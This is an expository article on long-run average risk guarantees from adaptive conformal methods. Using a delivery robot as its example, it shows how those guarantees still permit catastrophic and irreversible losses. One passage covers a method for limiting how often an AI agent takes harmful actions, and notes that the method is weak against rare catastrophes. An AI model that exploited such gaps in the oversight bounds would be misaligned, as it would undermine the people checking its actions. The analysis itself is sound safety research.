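# Catastrophic and irreversible losses under long-run average risk guarantees

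## What does a long-run average risk guarantee promise?

A long-run average risk guarantee (an *average guarantee*, for short) is a mathematical proof about a system that makes decisions repeatedly. It shows that, over T rounds, the mean of the losses the system actually incurs is at most a target the user chooses plus a term that shrinks as T grows. The methods that come with these proofs are simple. They make the system more cautious after a large loss and slightly less cautious after a round with little or no loss. They appeal to statisticians and roboticists because the proof requires no statistical model of the environment. The guarantee holds even if the data drift, jump, or come from an opponent who wants the system to fail.

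An average loss can be low even when one of the losses in it is a disaster. A loss is catastrophic if a single occurrence is unacceptable, and irreversible if no later decision can restore the earlier situation. Whether a limit on the average protects against such losses depends on what the proof establishes and what it assumes.

### Adjusting caution after each loss

For example, a delivery robot might cross a busy square in a series of short rounds. In each round, it predicts where the pedestrians will walk and plans its next movement from those predictions, which may be wrong. It then observes where people went and records a loss between 0 and 1. The loss is 0 if nobody had to react to the robot, 1 if the robot hit someone, and something in between for a close pass.

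One number, the control variable λ, sets how boldly the robot behaves. Let λ be its speed limit near people in metres per second, with any value at or below zero meaning that it stands still. A larger λ is therefore a more aggressive setting. After every round the robot changes λ by this rule:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(ε − loss(t))

Here ε is the target, the average loss per round that the user is willing to accept, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far λ moves in response to one round's loss. If the loss was below the target, λ rises. If it was above, λ falls. With ε = 0.1, η = 0.5 and a first speed limit of 1 metre per second, three rounds might go like this:

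| Round | λ | What happens | Loss | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Nobody is near | 0 | 1.00 + 0.5 × (0.1 − 0) = 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.05 | A pedestrian jumps aside | 0.6 | 1.05 + 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.6) = 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.80 | A pedestrian slows down | 0.2 | 0.80 + 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = 0.75 |

The mean loss so far is about 0.27, well over the target. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because its shrinking term is still large after three rounds. A collision lowers the speed limit by 0.45 and each round without loss raises it by 0.05, so after nine such rounds the robot is back to the speed at which it hit someone.

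### Where the rule comes from

The rule began as a way to correct forecasts. Instead of a single number, a forecaster can give a prediction set, a range of values meant to contain the true outcome. Conformal inference is a standard technique for building such sets. It uses the model's errors on past cases to make the range wide enough to cover most of them. The usual guarantee is that the set contains the next outcome with probability 1 − α, where α is the error rate the user tolerates. This guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

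Stock markets do not behave like that, and neither do most things that change over time. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, therefore let the working error level α(t) move. After each round their method adds γ(α − err(t)) to it, where γ is a step size and err(t) is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 if it did not. This is the robot's rule in different notation. They tested the method on daily share prices with a target of 10 per cent misses. They picked four stocks out of twelve because the ordinary fixed method clearly failed on them. On these four, the adaptive method kept its two-year hit rate within the range that independent 10 per cent errors would produce. One of the four was Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, and the fixed method failed to cover its volatility in the 2008 crisis.

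Two extensions led from forecasts to decisions. *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (Feldman, Ringel and colleagues, 2022) replaced the hit-or-miss error with any bounded loss, such as the share of pixels in a depth image whose true distance falls outside the predicted range. A larger value of its parameter means more caution, so its update has the opposite sign. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) then dropped the prediction sets and applied the update to the decision itself. The reason was practical. After one bad forecast, a robot that avoids prediction sets widens all of them, even if the forecast concerned a pedestrian far from its path, and it may then find no way through the crowd. In a simulation on drone footage of a university campus, a robot that tuned its decisions directly crossed the scene about 29 per cent faster than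 one that tuned prediction sets.

### The theorem

The robot's guarantee depends on a condition that Lekeufack and colleagues call *eventual safety*. There must be a cautious setting, λsafe, and a number of rounds, K, such that whenever λ stays at or below λsafe for K rounds, the mean loss over those rounds is at most the target, whatever the pedestrians do. The condition allows K rounds because a moving robot cannot become safe instantly. It has to brake or steer out of a group of people, and it may keep incurring losses in the meantime.

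If the condition holds, and the first setting λ(1) is no lower than λsafe − η, then after any number of rounds t from K onwards:

average loss after t rounds ≤ ε + [(λ(1) − λsafe)/η + K]/t

The quantity in square brackets is the *slack*, a fixed amount of total loss that the guarantee allows on top of ε times the number of rounds. Suppose the robot is safe in the required sense when it stands still, so that λsafe = 0, and that K is 10. With the numbers from the table, the slack is 1/0.5 + 10 = 12. The ceiling on the average loss is then 0.22 after 100 rounds, 0.112 after 1,000, and 0.1012 after 10,000.

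The original paper is inconsistent about the direction of λ. It introduces λ as an index that runs from the least to the most conservative decision, but soon afterwards associates a large λ with aggressive decisions. The theorem is correct only if a larger λ means a more aggressive decision. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024) restates the definition and the theorem consistently, with a smaller λ meaning a more cautious decision.

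The proof has two steps, and neither goes beyond arithmetic.

**Summing the updates.** Each round adds η(ε − loss) to λ. After t rounds, then, λ has moved from its first value by η times the sum of all the differences between target and loss:

λ(t+1) = λ(1) + η × [εt − (total loss)]

Solving for the total loss and dividing by t gives

average loss = ε + [λ(1) − λ(t+1)]/(ηt)

This is an exact identity. In the table, λ fell from 1.00 to 0.75 over three rounds, and 0.1 + 0.25/(0.5 × 3) is about 0.27, the mean of the three losses. The fall in λ is proportional to the amount by which the robot's total loss exceeds what the target allows. The average can stay far above the target over a long run only if λ keeps falling without limit.

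**Finding a floor.** It remains to show that λ cannot do that, which follows if λ never drops below a floor of λsafe − Kη. Suppose it does, and consider the first round in which this happens. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so λ moves by at most η per round. To fall more than Kη below λsafe, it must therefore have been below λsafe in each of the previous K rounds. (The condition on the first setting ensures that there were at least K.) By eventual safety, the mean loss over those rounds was at most ε, so the K updates cannot have lowered λ overall. This means λ was already below the floor K rounds earlier, which contradicts this being the first such round.

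Substituting the floor for λ(t+1) in the identity gives the theorem. The condition on λ(1) only simplifies the bound. Lekeufack and colleagues point out that a robot that starts at a lower setting still gets a bound of the same kind, with an excess over ε that shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

Gibbs and Candès had used the same two steps for prediction sets. Their bound keeps the error rate from ending up far below the target as well as far above it. The lower bound holds because a forecaster who becomes bold enough gives an empty set, which always misses. The theorem for decisions bounds the average only from above, because its assumptions don't imply that a bold robot will do harm.

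### What the proof assumes

The abstract of *Conformal Decision Theory* describes low risk "without any assumptions on the world model whatsoever". This is accurate as a description of the statistics. The summing step only adds up losses that have already happened, so it holds for independent data, for drifting data, and for pedestrians who react to the robot or set out to obstruct it. The predictions can also be bad. In a simulated stock-trading test, Lekeufack and colleagues gave their trading agent forecasts slightly *negatively* correlated with the actual returns, and the loss still stayed at the investor's limit. The proof also doesn't need the loss to rise steadily with λ, because it depends only on what happens at or below λsafe.

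Still, the proof makes three assumptions, and they concern the world as much as the algorithm.

The losses must lie in a known, finite range. Otherwise a single round could lower λ by any amount, and λ would have no lower bound. The range doesn't have to be 0 to 1, but any harm above its maximum has to be counted as the maximum.

The robot must observe its loss after each decision. If a pedestrian stumbles behind the robot and no sensor registers it, the event does not affect λ or appear in the identity. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) covers a setting where feedback arrives only in some rounds. The summing argument still holds, but it controls the average over only the observed rounds.

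Eventual safety is by far the most demanding of the three. Prediction sets satisfy it automatically, because a forecaster can always give the set of all possible values, which never misses, so K is 1. A robot has no equivalent option, and Lekeufack and colleagues say that establishing a safe decision takes knowledge of the particular domain. Even standing still may not be safe. In their experiments, the robot that relied on prediction sets sometimes stopped because it had no free path, and pedestrians then walked into it. The printed definition covers rounds 1 to K, but the proof applies it to any K consecutive rounds in the run. The robot must therefore be able to return to a low loss from whatever situation it is in at, say, round 5,000, which it cannot do if an earlier loss was irreversible.

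### A realized average is not a probability

When a robot's risk is said to be "controlled at 10 per cent", the theorem behind the claim concerns the average loss over a finished run, which is the total loss divided by the number of rounds. It does not guarantee that the expected loss in the next round is at most 0.1, though people who hear the phrase will probably take it that way. The proof uses no probabilities, and both Lekeufack and colleagues and Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, call such guarantees retrospective. The average can be read as a probabilistic expectation after the fact, because if someone picks one of the finished rounds at random, the expected loss in it equals the average. But the next round is a particular round with particular people in the square, not a random pick from the past, so this reading does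 not apply to it.

A long-run average can be exactly on target even when a miss is certain in some rounds. Suppose a forecaster wants a 90 per cent hit rate and gives the set of all values nine times in a row, then the empty set, and repeats this cycle. The long-run hit rate is exactly 90 per cent, but the chance of a miss is 0 in nine rounds and 1 in the tenth, and none of the forecasts is informative. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) prove in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* that for any error rate up to one half, an uninformative method of this kind achieves perfect average coverage. They propose averaging the distance between each round's coverage and the target, so that rounds that are too safe cannot offset rounds that are too dangerous.

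The standard update rule can meet its target on average without having a stable chance of covering the next outcome. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that this happens even in a simple case, with independent data from one fixed distribution, a fixed model and a constant step size. For any rational error rate, the chance of covering the next outcome is 0 in infinitely many rounds and 1 in infinitely many others, while the average converges to the target. The threshold never settles because every observation moves it by a fixed fraction of the step size. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the chance of coverage does converge to the target on such data, but the bound on the average is looser when the data are arbitrary.

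*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) explains why the constant-step rule must depart from even an ideal forecaster, one whose chance of a miss is exactly 10 per cent in every round, independently. Over 10,000 rounds, the ideal forecaster will miss about 1,000 times, with a standard deviation of 30 that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The constant-step rule keeps the number of misses within a fixed distance of the target, however long the run. In a long enough run, that is less variation than chance would produce, so the rule must make misses more likely after a stretch with few of them and less likely after a stretch with many. The paper proves that any method which keeps the count within a fixed distance of the target must depart from the ideal forecaster in a number of rounds proportional to the length of the run. A method that lets the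 average miss rate deviate from the target by an amount of order 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, does not have to depart this often.

The robot does the same thing when the square is quiet. Each round without a loss raises its speed limit by 0.05, whether the square will stay empty or a school is about to let out. Other things being equal, the higher limit makes the next round riskier.

Guarantees about the next round exist, but they need the kind of assumption that the average guarantee avoids. Lekeufack and colleagues also give one of these. If past cases are exchangeable with the new one, and the loss never falls as λ rises, they can choose λ so that the *expected* loss on the new case is at most ε. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, go further and aim to keep the risk of each newly chosen policy under the limit with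 high probability, although their guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it is exact only in the limit of many rounds. They assume that the situations the system faces are independent draws from one distribution, and that the user already has a fallback policy whose risk is known to be acceptable. The first assumption is doubtful for a robot in a public square, and the second presupposes much of what a safety engineer would be trying to show.

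A long-run average risk guarantee does not extend to shorter periods. *conformalForecast* (2026), a paper on forecasting software, notes that correct long-run average coverage does not imply correct coverage in every local window. Losses can cluster in a single afternoon while the yearly average still meets its target.

In one run of the pedestrian experiment in *Conformal Decision Theory*, the robot met its average distance target but still collided with a pedestrian. The loss was the negative of the distance to the nearest person, and the target was an average distance of at least 2 metres. The collision occurred at the lowest learning rate reported for the paper's method, where the robot kept an average distance of 3.3 metres. At the three higher learning rates, the robot also met the target but did not collide, which Lekeufack and colleagues attribute to faster adaptation to the people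 nearby. The experiment used one scene from one video, so it gives little evidence of how often such collisions would occur.

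## How many catastrophes can occur while the guarantee holds?

Multiplying both sides of the theorem by the number of rounds turns the bound on the average into a count:

total loss after T rounds ≤ εT + (λ(1) − λsafe)/η + K

Suppose the delivery robot records a loss of 1, a *full loss*, whenever it hits someone. Its operator sets a strict target of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1. The robot is safe as soon as it stands still, so λsafe = 0 and K = 1, and its first speed limit is 1 metre per second. Over 10,000 rounds the right-hand side is 100 + 10 + 1 = 111, so the guarantee still holds if the robot hits people in 111 of those rounds.

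An opponent who can see the speed limit can cause 110 collisions by stepping in front of the robot whenever the limit is above zero, so the high count isn't the result of a loose proof. The first 11 collisions come in a row and push λ just below zero. The opponent then waits about a hundred rounds for λ to become positive again, causes one more collision, and repeats this until the run ends.

The maximum number of collisions is εT plus a slack of 11. The slack is the same for a run of any length, but εT grows with the run. Over a million rounds the maximum is 10,011 collisions, even though the amount by which the average may exceed the target has fallen from 0.0011 to 0.000011.

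Allowing a certain number of failures is harmless in some settings. Lekeufack and colleagues also tested the rule on a simulated factory robot that picks items off a conveyor belt, with a target of 5 per cent failed grasps over 2,000 rounds. The factory loses one item with each failed grasp, so the manager only needs to know roughly how many to expect.

When a single loss is unacceptable, the obvious response is to lower the target. The table shows how this affects the delivery robot over 10,000 rounds.

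| Target ε | Learning rate η | εT | Slack | Most full losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 100 | 11 | 111 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 | 11 | 21 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |

Lowering the target does not reduce the slack, so as the target falls, the slack soon makes up most of the count. A higher learning rate does reduce the slack, bringing it closer to K but never below it.

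The slack grows when the system learns of losses late. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses the same rule to limit how often an AI agent takes harmful actions, and proves that a delay of up to D rounds adds D to the slack. If the operator hears about injuries 50 rounds after they happen, the number in the first row of the table becomes 161.

For prediction sets, the number of misses also has a lower limit. Under Gui and colleagues' version of the bound for a constant learning rate, a forecaster with errors scored from 0 to 1, a 1 per cent target and a learning rate of 0.1 must miss between 89 and 111 times in 10,000 rounds. Reducing the learning rate over time makes the chance of covering the next outcome steadier, but it widens this range. If the learning rate in round t is 1/√t, the number of misses over 10,000 rounds can differ from the target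 of 100 by up to 200, so the forecaster can miss up to 300 times.

### Quiet periods build up credit

The rule allows these losses to come all at once. Suppose the robot starts at λ = 0, standing still, with the same target and learning rate. Every round without a loss raises its speed limit by 0.001 metres per second, so after 5,000 rounds in an empty square the limit is 5 metres per second, a fast run. The amount by which λ exceeds λsafe is a kind of credit for later losses, which the robot built up while there was nobody to hit.

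A crowd then arrives, and each collision lowers the limit by 0.099. After 50 collisions in 50 rounds the limit is still 0.05, so the robot can hit a 51st person before it stops. The guarantee holds in every round, and the mean loss over all 5,051 is 0.0101, just under the theorem's ceiling of 0.0102 for a run of that length.

Raising the learning rate η doesn't help here, because it scales the credit that each collision uses and the credit that each quiet round adds by the same factor. With a target of 0.01, every 99 quiet rounds allow about one more collision in the burst, whatever η is.

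A real robot's top speed makes the problem worse in one respect. If the motor cannot go faster than 1 metre per second, λ = 5 and λ = 1 produce the same behaviour. But the rule still has to lower λ from 5 to 1, and the robot would hit 41 people before it slowed down at all.

Overman and Bayati give a minimal example of such a burst. Their system has one situation and two actions, one harmless and one that always causes a full loss. It chooses the harmful action in every round until its caution reaches a threshold. Each loss raises its caution by η(1 − ε), so a gap of 5 between its starting caution and the threshold gives the 51 collisions above. They use the example to prove that the slack's dependence on the gap and the learning rate cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

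In their example the gap exists at the start. Gibbs and Candès similarly describe their own bound as approximately tight for the worst behaviour right after the start. For a system that makes decisions, the danger can return at any point in the run, because a quiet period reopens the gap. The longer the system has run without incident, the wider the gap can be.

### Capping the credit

The natural fix is to cap λ. If an update would take λ above the cap, the robot sets it to the cap.

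This keeps the guarantee, and the reason takes only a line or two. Each capped update gives a value no higher than the ordinary update would. Summing the updates therefore no longer gives an exact identity, but it gives an inequality in the useful direction:

total loss ≤ εT + [λ(1) − λ(T+1)]/η

The floor under λ also still holds, because its proof concerns only rounds in which λ is below λsafe, where the cap has no effect. Overman and Bayati use an update of this kind in one of their experiments. Their control variable measures caution, so they stop it from falling below zero.

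For prediction sets, Gibbs and Candès prove that the working error level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, where γ is the step size. When the level gets too high, the prediction set is empty and certain to miss, and that miss lowers the level. The robot gets no such correction when it drives fast across an empty square, because doing so causes no loss.

With a cap 1 metre per second above λsafe, the longest burst after a quiet period of any length is 11 collisions at a learning rate of 0.1, 2 at a rate of 1, and a single collision at any rate above about 1.01. No learning rate prevents the first collision, because the rule lowers λ only after a loss. Only a cap at λsafe would prevent it, but then the robot would never move.

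Capping λ at 1 also would not have prevented any of the 110 collisions, because the opponent who caused them never let λ rise above its starting value of 1.

A very high learning rate can guarantee a minimum gap between losses. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a version of the rule that adjusts prediction sets. With a target of 1 per cent, no stretch of 100 rounds contains more than one miss. The proof requires a learning rate more than 200 times the largest possible forecast error. At such a rate, one miss pushes the threshold far beyond any possible error, and the next prediction sets contain every possible value, so a robot that worked this way would stand still for most of the 100 rounds after hitting someone.

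*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) addresses clustered errors differently, by combining several forecasters, each active over a different stretch of time, to control errors over every interval and not just over the whole run. This is an improvement for anyone who would be harmed by many errors in a short period. But a 1 per cent average error rate over 100 rounds still allows one miss, which is too many if the loss is catastrophic.

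### When the bound excludes every catastrophe

The guarantee rules out a full loss if the permitted total is below 1. The theorem requires λ(1) to be at least λsafe − η, so the term (λ(1) − λsafe)/η is never less than −1. If K is 2 or more, the slack alone is therefore at least 1, and the guarantee cannot rule out a catastrophe however small the target is.

That leaves K = 1. The condition is then

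εT + (λ(1) − λsafe)/η + 1 < 1

and rearranging it gives

λ(1) + ηεT < λsafe

The left-hand side of the last line is the highest value λ can reach, attained when all T rounds pass without loss. So the bound excludes a full loss exactly when λ cannot reach λsafe during the run.

In the most generous case, λ starts at λsafe − η, and the target ε must be below 1/T, which is 0.0001 for 10,000 rounds. The robot then starts with a speed limit of −0.1, so it stands still. Over the whole run, λ rises by less than 0.1, so the robot never moves and never hits anyone.

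The robot would be just as safe with the update rule switched off, because the protection comes entirely from the assumption that standing still is harmless. The protection also ends once more than 1/ε rounds have passed without a loss, because λ is then above λsafe and a full loss becomes possible. Someone who wants this protection must therefore decide in advance how long the robot will run.

Overman and Bayati say their method is less well suited to extremely rare catastrophic events, and they recommend using it alongside a monitor that checks individual actions.

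### Near misses as a warning

So far the robot has learned only from collisions. A defender of the method would reply that in practice the robot would also learn from near misses if the loss is graded, as in the three-round example. Disasters usually follow a series of smaller incidents, and these would slow the robot before it hit anyone.

This reply has considerable merit because near misses use up part of the permitted total, leaving less for collisions. If every collision comes with near misses whose losses add up to at least 4, each collision uses at least 5 units, and the ceiling falls from 111 collisions to 22.

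The higher the speed limit λ has risen, the more near misses it takes to stop the robot, and the warning may come too late. A near miss with a loss of 0.2 lowers λ by η × 0.19. At a learning rate of 0.1, a robot with a limit of 5 metres per second stops only after 264 consecutive near misses. If the limit is capped at 1, it stops after 53, or after 6 if the learning rate is also raised to 1. The pedestrian experiment of Lekeufack and colleagues, which targets a mean distance of 2 metres, shows the same dependence on the learning rate.

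The loss there varied with distance, and the control variable set how much weight the robot's planned path gave to keeping clear of the predicted pedestrians. The comparison planners in the same scene were one that ignored pedestrians, one that avoided adaptive prediction sets, and one with a fixed, very cautious setting.

| Planner | Learning rate | Mean distance (m) | Closer than this 5% of the time (m) | Minimum distance (m) | Collision |
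|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores pedestrians | – | 4.06 | 1.25 | 0.16 | yes |
| Avoids prediction sets | 0 | 5.20 | 1.84 | 0.08 | yes |
| Avoids prediction sets | 0.01 | 4.58 | 2.26 | 0.80 | yes |
| Avoids prediction sets | 0.1 | 4.77 | 2.28 | 0.79 | yes |
| Adjusts decisions | 50 | 3.30 | 0.87 | 0.61 | yes |
| Adjusts decisions | 100 | 3.79 | 1.68 | 1.14 | no |
| Adjusts decisions | 500 | 3.99 | 1.69 | 1.12 | no |
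| Adjusts decisions | 1,000 | 3.60 | 1.70 | 1.27 | no |
| Always cautious | – | 6.29 | 3.80 | 2.27 | no |

The paper doesn't give the distance that counts as a collision, but it evidently lies between 0.80 and 1.12 metres.

At a learning rate of 50, the robot had plenty of warning because it spent about a quarter of its time within roughly 2 metres of someone, and a twentieth within 0.87 metres. These warnings did not change its plan enough, although they did at the three higher learning rates, at least in this scene.

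The mean distance in the table is a poor guide to safety. Every planner met the 2-metre target, including the one that ignored pedestrians, which kept a larger mean distance than any of the runs that adjusted decisions. The prediction-set runs all had even larger means, and all of them ended in a collision. So a robot can meet the target without trying to avoid anyone, and the target cannot explain why three of the runs had no collisions. Those runs must have avoided collisions because the robot reacted quickly to people nearby, and the guarantee is the same whether it reacts quickly or slowly. The always cautious planner was also safe, but it never reached its goal.

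The reply fails altogether when there are no near misses to learn from. A child may run out from behind a parked van, so that the distance to the nearest person falls from ten metres to zero within one round. Or the brakes may fail, and the robot's record of distances contains no information about its brakes, even if it has kept a perfect distance for months. In such cases the graded loss stays at 0 until it jumps to 1, so the robot enters the critical round with all the credit it has built up.

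*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses the adaptive rule to tune a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to failure. The filter relies on a learned estimate of how safe the next state will be. The proof limits how often, averaged over the run, this estimate errs by more than the filter allows for. The argument for early warning, that the filter becomes stricter in time to prevent failure, also assumes that errors in the estimate go together with real changes in safety, and the paper states this assumption explicitly. It concedes that the filter may sometimes let through an action with a bad estimated outcome, but argues that failure isn't inevitable then, since the estimate is only approximate and the system may still recover. This is a fair answer when a robot can still brake, but it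 doesn't cover actions from which the robot cannot recover.

The standard adaptive method responds only to whether a miss occurred, so it controls how often violations happen but not how large they are. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) makes this criticism and proposes a loss that combines the miss with its physical severity, so that a severe event has a greater effect on the next decision. Wu and colleagues also add a response to the size of the error, but they make it fade when the error is very large so that one outlier cannot distort later forecasts. In the example they plot, this extra response peaks at about 0.22 for an error of around 1.5 units and is below 0.001 for an error of 10. This is sensible for forecasting electricity demand, but a robot's only warning of danger may be a single outlier.

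### When the losses fall on one kind of situation

An average over the whole run can also meet its target when all the losses occur in one place. Suppose one round in a hundred takes the delivery robot past a school gate, and it hits someone there every time. In 10,000 rounds this makes 100 collisions, which a target of 0.01 allows. After each collision, the rule lowers the speed limit by 0.099. The robot then spends 99 rounds in quiet streets, where it was already safe, and each round raises the limit by 0.001. So it drives more slowly in those streets but is back at its old speed when it next reaches the school gate.

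Zecchin and Simeone (2024), in *Localized Adaptive Risk Control*, found a milder form of this in medical images. They used 2,098 images from five collections to calibrate a model that marks tumours, with a target of missing 10 per cent of tumour pixels. The long-run average reached the target. They then tested the model on 50 more images from each collection, and it missed 8 per cent of the tumour pixels in one collection and 32 per cent in another. At a hospital whose patients resemble those in the second collection, the model would perform much worse than its long-run average.

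Their remedy replaces the single threshold with one that depends on the situation. The new threshold adds a function of the input to a number shared by all situations. The shared number moves after every round, as before. The function changes most for inputs similar to the one just seen and hardly at all for very different ones. A collision at a school gate would then lower the speed limit mainly at school gates and similar places. In the tumour test, this evened out the miss rates. The model marked larger areas in the hardest collection, while the areas in the collections where it already did well stayed about the same. In a test on electricity demand in New South Wales, the method also reduced the excess misses at weekends.

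The guarantee becomes weaker in exchange. For independent data from one fixed distribution, Zecchin and Simeone prove a limit on the loss in each kind of situation, but it holds only as the number of rounds goes to infinity, and the permitted excess over the target grows as the method distinguishes situations more finely. For arbitrary data, they prove that the average loss over the whole run is at most the target plus a shrinking term and a constant. The constant is the largest possible loss multiplied by a number that sets the strength of the local adjustment. In their main experiments, the largest possible loss and this number are both 1, so the bound is above 1 and excludes no possible run. The measured averages did converge to the target, so the weakness is in the proven bound rather than the method's observed performance.

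Someone also has to choose how to measure similarity between situations. If the measure compares only street widths, it treats a school gate at 8 a.m. and the same gate on a Sunday as similar. For a situation unlike any the robot has met, the local part is close to zero and only the shared number applies. Zecchin and Simeone point out that a limit for every individual situation, which would avoid the choice, is generally impossible without further assumptions, unless the forecaster gives uninformative sets. Their method must also store every past input, although they offer a variant that gives up some accuracy to save memory.

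The simplest way to localize is to run a separate controller for each kind of situation. Zecchin and Simeone use this as a comparison in a wireless network, with one controller for places near the transmitter and another for places far from it. The theorem applies in full to each controller, but each also has its own slack. If the delivery robot had 20 controllers, each with the settings from the start of this section, the permitted total over 10,000 rounds would rise from 111 to 100 + 20 × 11 = 320.

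A separate controller can still be an improvement for any one kind of situation. If the robot passes a school gate 50 times in the run, a single controller allows a collision every time, while a separate one allows at most 11. But the slack doesn't shrink with the number of visits, so if the robot passes the gate only ten times, the separate controller also allows a collision every time.

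## What happens to the guarantee when a loss cannot be undone?

In the examples so far, the delivery robot keeps running after every collision, and the update rule slows it down for the next round. But if a lorry crushes the robot, it can't continue. We can model this with two states, *working* and *destroyed*. In each round, a working robot has a chance of being destroyed that depends on its speed. A destroyed robot stays destroyed whatever λ is, so *destroyed* is an absorbing state, meaning one that the system never leaves.

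### Three ways to record destruction

The theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1 for every round, so the designer of the loss function must decide what to record after the robot is destroyed. They can record a loss of 1 for that round and 0 for every later round, record 1 for every later round as well, or end the run. Suppose a lorry crushes the robot in round 1,000 of a planned 10,000, and nothing else goes wrong. The settings are the same as in the count of 111 collisions: ε = 0.01, η = 0.1, λ(1) = 1, λsafe = 0 and K = 1.

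| What the designer records | Average loss | Theorem's ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| One full loss, then zeros | 0.0001 | 0.0111 |
| A full loss in every round from 1,000 onwards | 0.9001 | 0.0111 |
| One full loss, and the run ends | 0.001 | 0.021 |

A loss of 1 counted once adds only 1/T to the average over T rounds, so a long run can still meet almost any target. The average falls after the crash because the wrecked robot has no more collisions. The rule treats these collision-free rounds like any others, and by round 10,000 it has raised the wreck's speed limit to 10.9 metres per second. A robot that survived the whole run but had a near miss with a loss of 0.2 every hundred rounds would average 0.002, twenty times the destroyed robot's average.

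It is also natural to record the loss only once when the irreversible harm falls on someone else. If the robot kills a pedestrian and drives on, 99 rounds without loss return λ to its value before the death. Standing still remains harmless, so the theorem applies in full, but only because the death is recorded as an ordinary loss that later rounds without loss can offset.

Assigning a loss of 1 to every round after the robot is destroyed avoids this, but then eventual safety fails, because no cautious setting can bring the average loss down to the target. A larger K doesn't help, because the average over any number of those rounds is still 1.

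By round 1,000 the speed limit λ has risen to 1.999, and every round from then on lowers it by 0.099. After 21 losses it is below zero, where a working robot would stand still. After 22 it is −0.179, which is below the proof's lower bound of λsafe − Kη, or −0.1. The proof uses eventual safety to conclude that λ cannot fall further once it is below λsafe. That step fails here because the loss was still 1, so the update lowered λ by another 0.099. By the end of the run λ is −889.1, but the robot is still wrecked and the loss is still 1.

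The summing step still works, and it gives an average loss of 0.01 + (1 + 889.1)/(0.1 × 10,000) = 0.9001, as in the table. But the floor is gone, and without it the identity does not limit the average.

This failure is easy to miss because Lekeufack and colleagues' definition covers only rounds 1 to K. Someone who checks the condition at the start of a run, with a working robot, will find that it holds, since a robot that stands still in round 1 suffers no loss. But the definition requires a low loss for every possible sequence of situations, so a reader who counts "already destroyed" as a possible situation would see the problem. When losses are recorded this way, eventual safety holds only if no speed the rule might set could destroy the robot, and anyone who could show that would not need the average guarantee to protect it.

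The remaining option is to end the run when the robot is destroyed. The bound holds after every round from K onwards, including the last, but it does not limit when the robot is destroyed. An operator could lose a thousand robots in a row, with each meeting its guarantee through its final round. For a robot destroyed in its first 11 rounds, the bound is above 1, so it rules nothing out.

### Survival is a product

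The operator of a robot that can be destroyed needs to know how likely the robot is to survive a whole run. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) make this probability the objective of a learning system in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Each round's score is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The product of these scores is the probability of surviving the whole run. The rounds do not have to be independent, because each score is conditional on survival up to that point.

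The *hazard* is the chance of destruction in a round, given survival so far. At a constant hazard of 0.001, the robot survives 1,000 rounds with probability 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. Its chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is about 0.005 per cent. The average hazard is 0.001 in both cases, so any target for the average is either met in both or missed in both. A 99 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 rounds requires a constant hazard of about one in a million.

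It isn't enough for the hazard to shrink as the system gains experience. The table compares four hazards over 10,000 rounds. Those that depend on the round number t start at t = 2, because at t = 1 they would all equal 1.

| Hazard in round t | Average hazard | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.005% |
| 1/√t | 0.02 | practically zero |
| 1/t | 0.0009 | 0.01% |
| 1/t² | 0.00006 | 50% |

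With a hazard of 1/√t, the average hazard over T rounds is roughly 2/√T, which goes to zero as T grows. The chance of survival also goes to zero, but much faster, and is roughly one in a billion after only 100 rounds. With a hazard of 1/t, the chances of surviving each round are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so the chance of surviving all T rounds is exactly 1/T. With a hazard of 1/t², the chance of survival levels off at one half instead of going to zero.

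The chance of surviving an endless run is above zero only if the hazards of all its rounds add up to a finite number and none of them is 1. The average hazard can go to zero even when the total grows without limit, as long as the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This is why Plaut and colleagues reject the usual aim of learning theory, an average shortfall that goes to zero, and require the total chance of catastrophe to go to zero. They also point out that a guarantee on the geometric mean of the scores is too weak. At a constant hazard of 0.001, the geometric mean stays at 0.999 while the chance of survival falls toward zero as the run gets longer.

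The update rule cannot respond to the hazard itself, because the operator sees only whether the robot was destroyed, not how likely that was. Suppose destruction is the only loss, with no near misses before it. A robot that starts at a standstill and survives 1,000 rounds will then be moving at 1 metre per second. If the hazard at that speed and above is at least 0.001 per round, the robot's chance of surviving another 10,000 rounds is at most 0.005 per cent. Capping the speed at 1 metre per second would keep the hazard from changing but would not reduce it. The rule makes its first correction only after the robot is destroyed, so destruction is certain over a long enough run.

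### The same assumption in reinforcement learning

Theorists of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, faced this problem well before anyone applied the update rule to decisions. They usually model a system as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states, the available actions, and the chance that each action leads to each next state. They measure a learner by its regret, the gap between its total reward and that of a reference policy over the same run.

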